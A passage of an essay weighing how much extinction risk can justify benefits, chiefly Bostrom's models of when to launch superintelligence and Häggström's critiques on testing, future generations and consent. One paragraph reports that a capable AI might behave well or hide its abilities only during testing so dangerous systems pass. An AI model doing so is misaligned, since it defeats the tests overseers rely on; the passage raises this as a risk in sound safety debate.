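If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, it hardly matters how safe the world becomes afterwards, because humanity is so unlikely to survive that long. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving and should do a great deal to improve that chance. If it lasts a year, the chance is about 4 × 10^-36, and the person would do better to enjoy the time they have.

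#### Why would the danger end?

The reply therefore works only if the risk falls soon and by a large amount. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains in much detail how wisdom would make extinction thousands of times less likely. Greater unity between countries could help, because a country acting alone has less reason to pay for everyone else's safety. But China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a united world would act for less than seven times as many people as either country does now.

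Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that a society that spends its resources well would eventually drive the risk towards zero, because as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and safety matters more. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. He mainly objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly worry about new technology. Safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, equipment that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

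Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. A few colonies on Mars might not stop a hostile artificial intelligence or an engineered disease. Settlements around distant stars would be better protected, but humanity would need many millennia to build them.

These objections weaken the case for a rapid and permanent fall in risk, but they don't show that it won't happen. Thorstad also defers discussion of the argument that advanced artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks.

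### Averaging over the models

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on an effective altruism forum, takes up that possibility and argues that nobody should be certain the risk will stay high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state with almost no risk of extinction, and a 10% chance that it would survive long enough to get there. Preventing extinction now is then about 100 times less valuable than if a safe future were guaranteed. The 10^16 lives at stake are reduced to 10^14, so saving 10 million lives justifies an added risk of at most one in ten million.

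This is a strong objection to relying on the constant-risk model alone. In that model, the expected loss from extinction is 5 billion lives when r is 20% and each century holds a billion lives. A one-in-two-million chance of Bostrom's 10^16 lives adds another 5 billion to the expected loss, which halves the acceptable risk. To keep the acceptable risk near one in 500, a person has to be almost certain that humanity won't have such a long future.

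The post gives the same response to Thorstad's third criticism, that forecasts of falling birth rates make a huge population less likely. Even if the chance that people will try to create as large a population as possible is 1%, the expected number of lives falls by a factor of only 100.

But the two 10% figures are illustrations, not estimates supported by evidence. A commenter on the post observes that the argument for reducing risk now assumes that some powerful technology can reduce every other danger almost to zero, which people who don't believe in superintelligence will reject. Another replies that very large promised rewards usually do become less likely as they grow, and sees no reason why astronomical ones should be different.

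The averaging argument also has no clear stopping point. The post gives a one-in-a-trillion chance to a technology that doubles the number of happy minds with each fixed addition of energy, which could produce far more than 10^52 of them. An even less likely scenario with an even larger population could add more to the average than that one does. If people keep adding such scenarios, the average may never settle at a finite number, and the break-even formula requires a finite loss.

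### Losses without a finite average

A catastrophe can have an infinite expected loss even if every possible version of it is only finitely bad. Suppose that climate change might cut consumption to 1/2 of its present level with probability 1/2, to 1/4 with probability 1/4, to 1/8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Suppose also that the utility of living on a fraction c of present consumption is −1/c. The possible utilities are then −2, −4, −8 and so on. Each one multiplied by its probability is −1, so the expected utility is an endless sum of −1s, which is infinitely negative. The St Petersburg gamble has the same structure, but with prizes instead of losses, so its expected value is infinitely positive.

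In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved a general result of this kind about climate change, which he called the dismal theorem. Scientists estimate the severity of climate change from limited data. Weitzman showed that the remaining uncertainty can have a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of worse outcomes falls too slowly to offset how bad they are. Under a utility function that economists often use, society should then give up unlimited present consumption to secure a little more in the future. Weitzman avoided this conclusion by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, but the amount society should give up then depends heavily on the limit.

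The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about probabilities and utilities. In the example above, for instance, if the utility of consumption is the natural logarithm of c instead of −1/c, the same probabilities give an expected utility of about −1.4. Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman's assumptions imply that society would pay an unlimited amount to avoid even a tiny chance of consumption falling to zero.

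#### A future with no expected value

Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the value of humanity's future may have no average, finite or infinite. He imagines that life spreads into clusters, perhaps in different galaxies, which the expansion of the universe eventually isolates from one another. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. The more clusters there are, the less likely it is that all of them will die out.

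In this model, the probability of extremely large totals falls more slowly than the totals grow. Wilkinson approximates the model with a gamble called the Aquila game, in which a total 100 times as large is only about ten times less likely to be exceeded. Life might also be miserable on average, so the total could be hugely negative. The good outcomes contribute an infinite amount to the expected value and the bad outcomes an infinite negative amount, so their sum is undefined.

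Wilkinson argues that we can't be certain that physics prevents endless growth, or that some disaster could strike every cluster at once. If the model has any positive probability, however small, the expected value of the whole future is undefined. Expected value theory then can't compare any two real options, even two breakfast cereals that would affect the future in exactly the same way.

#### Wilkinson's repair

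Wilkinson repairs the theory by adding up an option's possible outcomes in a particular order. Wilkinson ranks them from worst to best, removes an equal share of the probability from each end, such as the worst 1% and the best 1%, and adds up the remaining values weighted by their probabilities. Wilkinson then repeats the calculation, removing smaller and smaller shares. If the results approach a finite number, that number is the option's value. For an ordinary gamble, it equals the expected value, and for the symmetrical Aquila game it is zero.

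The extended version of the theory compares two options by matching their outcomes, worst with worst, median with median, and so on, and applying the same procedure to the differences. Under this theory, the two cereals are equally good, and saving a child's life is better than doing nothing if the distant future is the same either way. Reducing the risk of extinction makes things better if the future is more likely to be good than bad, and worse if it is more likely to be bad.

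Under the repaired theory, if the future resembles the Aquila game but is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of reaching it is better than any finite benefit to people now. So the public health programme can't justify any increase in the risk of extinction by saving 10 million lives, or even 8 billion. This is the anti-continuity judgement, and here it follows from a theory that is neutral about risk and assigns a finite value to every outcome.

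One drawback of the repair is that it violates independence, although Wilkinson says that any theory of this kind must violate either independence or some other plausible condition. Removing equal shares from each end may also seem arbitrary, since one could instead approach the best outcomes twice as fast as the worst. He answers that only equal shares always give a symmetrical gamble the value at its midpoint. He also accepts that the repaired theory might fail under more complicated models of the future.

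Wilkinson considers another solution, a utility function that levels off quickly enough for very good and very bad futures. This makes the expected loss from extinction finite again, so some added risk of it is small enough to accept for 10 million lives. But additional lives then count for less when the total is already large. Beckstead and Thomas found the same drawback in a ceiling on value.

Someone who wants every life to count equally could instead insist that the future's value has a physical limit. *High risk, low reward* points out that humanity can reach only a finite amount of space. If that makes unlimited value impossible, the expected loss is finite, however large. But Wilkinson's argument needs only some chance that unlimited value is possible anyway, so this reply works only for someone who puts that chance at exactly zero.

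## Superintelligence, longer lives and the risk of extinction

If future people count, saving 10 million lives can justify only a tiny increase in the risk of extinction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive now. The catastrophe is still extinction, but the gain is a much longer life for everyone who survives. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence today would raise life expectancy even if it had almost a 97% chance of killing everyone.

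Superintelligence is artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Bostrom does not define either term exactly, and he treats the launch as a single event to keep his models simple.

Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will probably die within months without it. About 170,000 people die every day, so declining to build superintelligence isn't safe for anyone alive now.

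### From 40 years to 1,400

Worldwide, life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left. He supposes superintelligence would produce medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. If that chance never rose, their life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

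Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 97.1%. This is the general break-even formula with A at 1,400, B at 40 and C at 0. The gain is 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so g/(g + L) is 1,360/1,400. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the gain would be 20 and the limit would be 20/60, or 33.3%.

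In the pill and collider examples, the loss was far larger than the gain. Here the gain is 34 times the loss, because people who decline will die within decades anyway. So the result is closer to the converse claim, that a large enough gain can justify a large risk.

A launch might also make each year of life better. If q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after the launch, and m0 and m1 are the yearly risks of death, launching is better when

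x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

Doubling the quality of life raises the limit from 97.1% to 98.6%. If life expectancy rises only to 60 years, the same doubling raises the limit from 33.3% to 66.7%.

These limits depend on what would happen without superintelligence. Suppose that ordinary medical research has a 25% chance of giving people alive now the same 1,400 years. Forgoing superintelligence then gives them an expected 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 1,400 = 380 years, and the limit falls from 97% to 73%.

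In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom denied that the simple model makes a 97% risk acceptable. He said it shows only that life expectancy would rise under the given assumptions. The model leaves out who gains and who loses, and it gives the thousandth extra year of life the same weight as the first.

### Waiting for a safer launch

The simple model includes only two options, launching now and never launching. People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. But about 2.5% of people in the model die each year, and those who die during the wait miss the longer life that a successful launch would bring.

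Suppose that safety work reduces the risk of extinction at a steady proportional rate r. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, further delay stops bringing a net benefit once the risk of extinction falls to about 19%. Another year of waiting would then cut that risk by about two percentage points, but it would also lower people's chance of living to see a successful launch by about the same amount.

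The waiting times below come from Bostrom's model, and the second column comes from the formula above:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if it is now 50% | Wait if it is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
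| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Being able to wait for safer technology greatly lowers the largest acceptable risk. Without safety progress, people who don't launch die in about 40 years, and the largest acceptable risk is 97%. With progress of 10% a year, they can launch a little later at a lower risk, and the limit falls to 19%.

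The best wait is short when safety work is either very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. At a 50% risk of extinction, someone who expects progress of 1% a year should launch immediately, while someone who expects 10% should wait 9.4 years. So people who are more pessimistic about safety research may have more reason to launch now.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

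Many people care less about benefits that come later. With a 3% annual discount rate in Bostrom's model, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life now, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Without safety progress, the largest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best length of time to wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3.

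Making life after the launch twice as good shortens that wait to 6.7 years, and making it ten times as good shortens it to 4.1 years. But no improvement could justify launching immediately in this case. As life after the launch gets better, the highest risk at which an immediate launch is justified rises only towards 34%, because people also have more reason to make sure they survive to enjoy it.

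People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom allows for this with a utility function in which doubling discounted, quality-adjusted life raises utility by only about 67%. When life after the launch is twice as good, this lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, and people then launch at a risk of about 21%.

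Someone could be much more cautious than this. With the utility function from the deathbed example, x/(x + 100), and definite lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, the largest acceptable risk in a choice between now and never is 69%. A person with a function of this shape would refuse a 10% risk only if they got half of all the value life could offer from the next four and a half years. A ceiling on the value of a longer life therefore lowers the largest acceptable risk, but doesn't easily bring it down to a level that most people would consider safe.

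### Pausing just before the launch

Progress in AI safety may not be steady. Researchers can't yet study the system they will eventually have to make safe, so Bostrom expects rapid progress when AGI first becomes available and slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until it arrives. The work then removes risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, and 5% after that. If the risk is 50% today, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives. At the end of the pause, the risk is about 20%.

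If people could also speed up the arrival of AGI, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip the five years, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. Bostrom summarises this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People would accept a higher risk of extinction to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

Researchers could use the pause to test the system. In Bostrom's model, the chance of failing a test equals the current risk of extinction. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, so passing one test hardly distinguishes them. Repeated tests can still identify very dangerous systems.

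Suppose AGI arrives on the same schedule, but people have no idea whether the risk is as low as 1% or as high as 99%. Testing then lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results let people launch earlier.

In the models, someone can choose the launch date, but Bostrom warns that real attempts to pause could move the work to less careful countries or into military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. Computing hardware would also keep improving during a pause, so progress might be dangerously abrupt afterwards. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to work on safety, which is possible only if the lead is long enough. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

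### Trading extinction risk for growth

The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where the main gain is economic growth. As Bostrom describes it, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the AI reduces mortality, the planner should tolerate a much higher total risk.

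A simplified example, with numbers that are not Jones's, shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. When the planner switches it off, the danger ends and people keep the standard of living they have reached. The planner chooses when to switch it off so as to maximize the utility of that standard of living multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it.

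Suppose also that a year of life is worth five times a person's current annual consumption. This is about right for someone with 40 years left who spends $50,000 a year, if a statistical life is worth $10 million. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's level. The table compares logarithmic utility with a function that curves more sharply. Both equal 5 at today's consumption (c = 1) and give the same value to the first extra dollar.

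| Utility of a year of life | Best time to run the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + ln(c) | 50 years | 148 times today's | 39% |
| 6 − 1/c | 6 years | 1.8 times today's | 6% |

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds as much utility as the last, so the planner runs the AI for decades. Under the more sharply curved function, utility can't exceed 6, so even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life by only a fifth. Someone with that function should accept at most a 17% risk of extinction to become infinitely rich.

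If the same AI also raised life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, success would be worth up to 6 × 80 = 480, compared with 5 × 40 = 200 for declining. The limit on acceptable risk would rise from 17% to 58%. The promise of longer lives can justify far larger risks than the promise of prosperity because extra wealth soon stops improving a year of life by much, while an extra year adds the full value of another year.

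### Disagreement about the probabilities

The mathematician Olle Häggström has criticised both the race to build superintelligence and Bostrom's paper. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who offers to save the passengers five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would refuse, and that AI companies have even more reason to hold back.

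Expected value supports the refusal. Someone with 40 years to live has about 21 million minutes left, so a gain of five minutes justifies a risk of death of at most about one in four million. The risk in the driver's offer is about 40,000 times that. Häggström adds that he wouldn't object to a manoeuvre with a fatality risk of 10^-30, or to an AI system with the same risk of ending civilisation. He accepts that some risks are small enough to take, but denies that the present risk from AI is one of them.

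The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the largest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström gives no figure for his own, but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be at least 10%. He also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new AI system. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

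Häggström thinks developers should have to show that a system's risk is small before they release it, and that their current tests can't show this. Developers can't test every situation that a system will meet once millions of people use it. A capable system might also behave well, or hide its abilities, only during testing. If so, dangerous systems would pass too often, and the tests would be less informative than Bostrom assumes in his model.

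On his blog, Häggström declines to give his own calculation. He believes a world with superintelligence is too unfamiliar for a mathematical model to give reliable results, and that numbers would only make the argument look more precise than it is. When introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also advises readers not to fixate on specific numbers.

Bostrom's tables take the risk of extinction as given, at values between 1% and 99%, and show what follows for someone who already has an estimate. But that person also needs to estimate how quickly safety work will reduce the risk and how much longer people would live after a successful launch. As with the collider, people who accept the same formula could still reach opposite decisions.

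The model also allows only two outcomes after a launch, long life and universal death. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the acceptable risk of building such a system could be higher than the acceptable risk of extinction. Some forum critics worry that a launch could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude or torment. If the bad outcome were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 1,360/2,800, or about 49%.

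### When humanity's survival matters too

Even people who agree on every probability may disagree about how bad extinction would be. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is struck that Bostrom now leaves out future generations, after doing so much to make philosophers take them seriously. He sees the omission as a way for Bostrom to promote a reckless policy while being able to deny recommending it.

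Counting future generations could greatly reduce the acceptable risk. In Bostrom's earlier conservative scenario, extinction would eliminate 10^18 years of life. Giving 8 billion people another 1,360 years each adds only about 10^13 years, which would justify a risk of about one in 90,000 instead of 97%. This assumes that humanity is otherwise safe and that superintelligence does nothing for later generations. Both assumptions are probably false, because a successful launch might protect humanity from other dangers.

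Binder's timing model, which Bostrom cites, deals with this possibility. In the model, humanity faces a background risk of extinction while it waits and a one-time risk when it launches superintelligence. A successful launch removes the background risk, and the only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of success equals the yearly background risk.

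Suppose safety work removes 10% of the launch risk each year. If the background risk of extinction is 20% per century, or about 0.2% a year, humanity should launch when the launch risk falls to about 2%. If we replace that background risk with the 2.5% chance that an average person dies in a given year, the threshold rises to about 19%, almost the same as in Bostrom's model. The two models differ mainly because the goal in this one is to prevent human extinction, while the goal in Bostrom's is to prevent the deaths of people alive today.

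In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that earlier generations who applied the reasoning in Bostrom's model would have risked everything for very slim chances of immortality. Suppose that each generation had a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way to live 1,400 years and would otherwise live another 40. Their average would rise from 40 to 41.36 years, enough to justify a 3.3% risk of extinction. If each generation took that risk and none succeeded, humanity would probably be extinct after 21 generations. Each gamble would have been good for the people who took it but bad for later generations.

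Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view that only existing people count. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies before combining them. This method is reasonable, and he used it in earlier papers for a view that counts everyone who might ever live. But nobody can use his results to decide when to launch until they decide how much weight to give to future people.

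Giving even a little weight to future generations can make a large difference. Another commenter adjusted the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 50% now and falls by 5% a year. People who care only about themselves should launch after about 9 years, when the risk is 32%, which gives them a life expectancy of 774 years. If they accept 696 years instead, they can wait almost 22 years, which halves the risk to about 16%.

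### Who gains and who dies

An average can also hide conflicts between people alive now. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. In his model of waiting, if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, someone with five years left to live should accept any risk below about 65%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to about 13%.

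Bostrom argues that the best launch date becomes earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst-off, as some ethical theories recommend. He considers the objection that 70 years of life are enough for anyone, which would favour the young and a later launch. He replies that life after 70 seems less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

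Bostrom's simple model also assumes that everyone who survives a successful launch gets the longer life. Critics in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doubt this. Suppose that only the richest 10% would get 1,400 years and everyone else would still have 40. The average would be 176 years, which seems to justify a 77% risk of extinction. But 90% of people would gain no extra years, so unless the launch benefited them in some other way, they should accept no added risk.

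Another critic responded to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of extinction can also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. Suppose that a launch would certainly kill 96% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 4% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Everyone's life expectancy before the launch would be 56 years, compared with 40 without it. Yet most people would consider the deal monstrous. The critic adds that a 96% chance of killing everyone is even worse, because the deal at least leaves survivors who could have descendants.

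Bostrom gave two replies besides denying that the simple model settles what is acceptable. One was that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. This difference is less clear when a developer knowingly launches a system that has a high chance of killing everyone, because the launch is also an act, even though it doesn't aim at anyone's death.

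He also replied that choosing the victims at random gives everyone the same chance but leaves them with very unequal outcomes, which many people consider bad in itself. That inequality may be a reason to dislike the deal. But if it makes the deal worse than the gamble, then extinction is better in one respect because it leaves nobody better off than anyone else, and few people who care about equality would want to say that. The critic's example therefore shows that a gain in everyone's life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch, even when everyone faces the same odds.

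### What people want

Bostrom's models measure how long and how well people would live, but people may want other things too. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many participants in the pill experiment refused the pill, which somewhat supports his view. But refusing left their lives as they were, and the money couldn't have protected them from ageing, so their answers are weak evidence of how people would respond to a treatment for a fatal condition.

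People also care about others, so an old person might prefer to delay the launch for the sake of a grandchild. Bostrom answers that the young also care about parents and grandparents who can't wait, so these preferences may roughly cancel. Häggström objects that this covers only concern for people who are already alive and leaves out the wish that humanity should continue.

Another critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said that people may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that most people already find technology and institutions mysterious, and that AI could explain them better. His only response to the wish that the world should not end was that it belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk. But that wish may be many people's main reason to refuse the gamble.

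Bostrom points out that people's stated preferences can differ from their real interests, because they may be misinformed or may say what others expect to hear. But anyone who launched superintelligence on those grounds would be overruling people for their own good. Häggström says he can accept some paternalism, but not the kind that takes a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people very long lives.

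### Who may take the risk?

An individual can't refuse a launch of superintelligence the way a patient with heart disease can refuse an operation, even one that would raise their life expectancy. A company could expose everyone on earth to the same risk, including people who have voted against the launch or never heard of it.

Häggström doesn't think the medical rule of informed consent can simply apply here. If everyone had a veto, nobody could carry out a large project that affects the public. If a majority were enough, the rest couldn't opt out, so it would no longer be informed consent in the medical sense. He therefore asks for collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his later essay, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He criticises Bostrom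 for not discussing consent at all.

When a forum critic made a similar complaint about the surgery comparison, Bostrom replied that weighing the pros and cons of an operation doesn't take the decision away from the patient. Similarly, one can study the best time to launch without saying who should choose it. He also expects the real decision to come from an imperfect process, so it is useful for people to know whether to push for an earlier or later launch.

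This reply defends the analysis, but it doesn't justify a developer in acting on it. A surgeon who expects an operation to succeed still needs the patient's consent. Häggström's demand for consent would therefore still apply even if everyone accepted Bostrom's estimates and agreed to leave future generations out of the analysis.

Requiring consent would also mean that people die while waiting for a majority to agree. In Bostrom's model, about a fifth of those now alive would die during a wait of 9.4 years, as in the earlier example, and some of them might have wanted to take the risk. Many people think it is worse to impose a new danger on someone than to leave them with an existing one. That view would justify asking more of those who want to launch than of those who want to wait, but it doesn't determine how large a majority should be enough, or who should speak for children and people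 not yet born.
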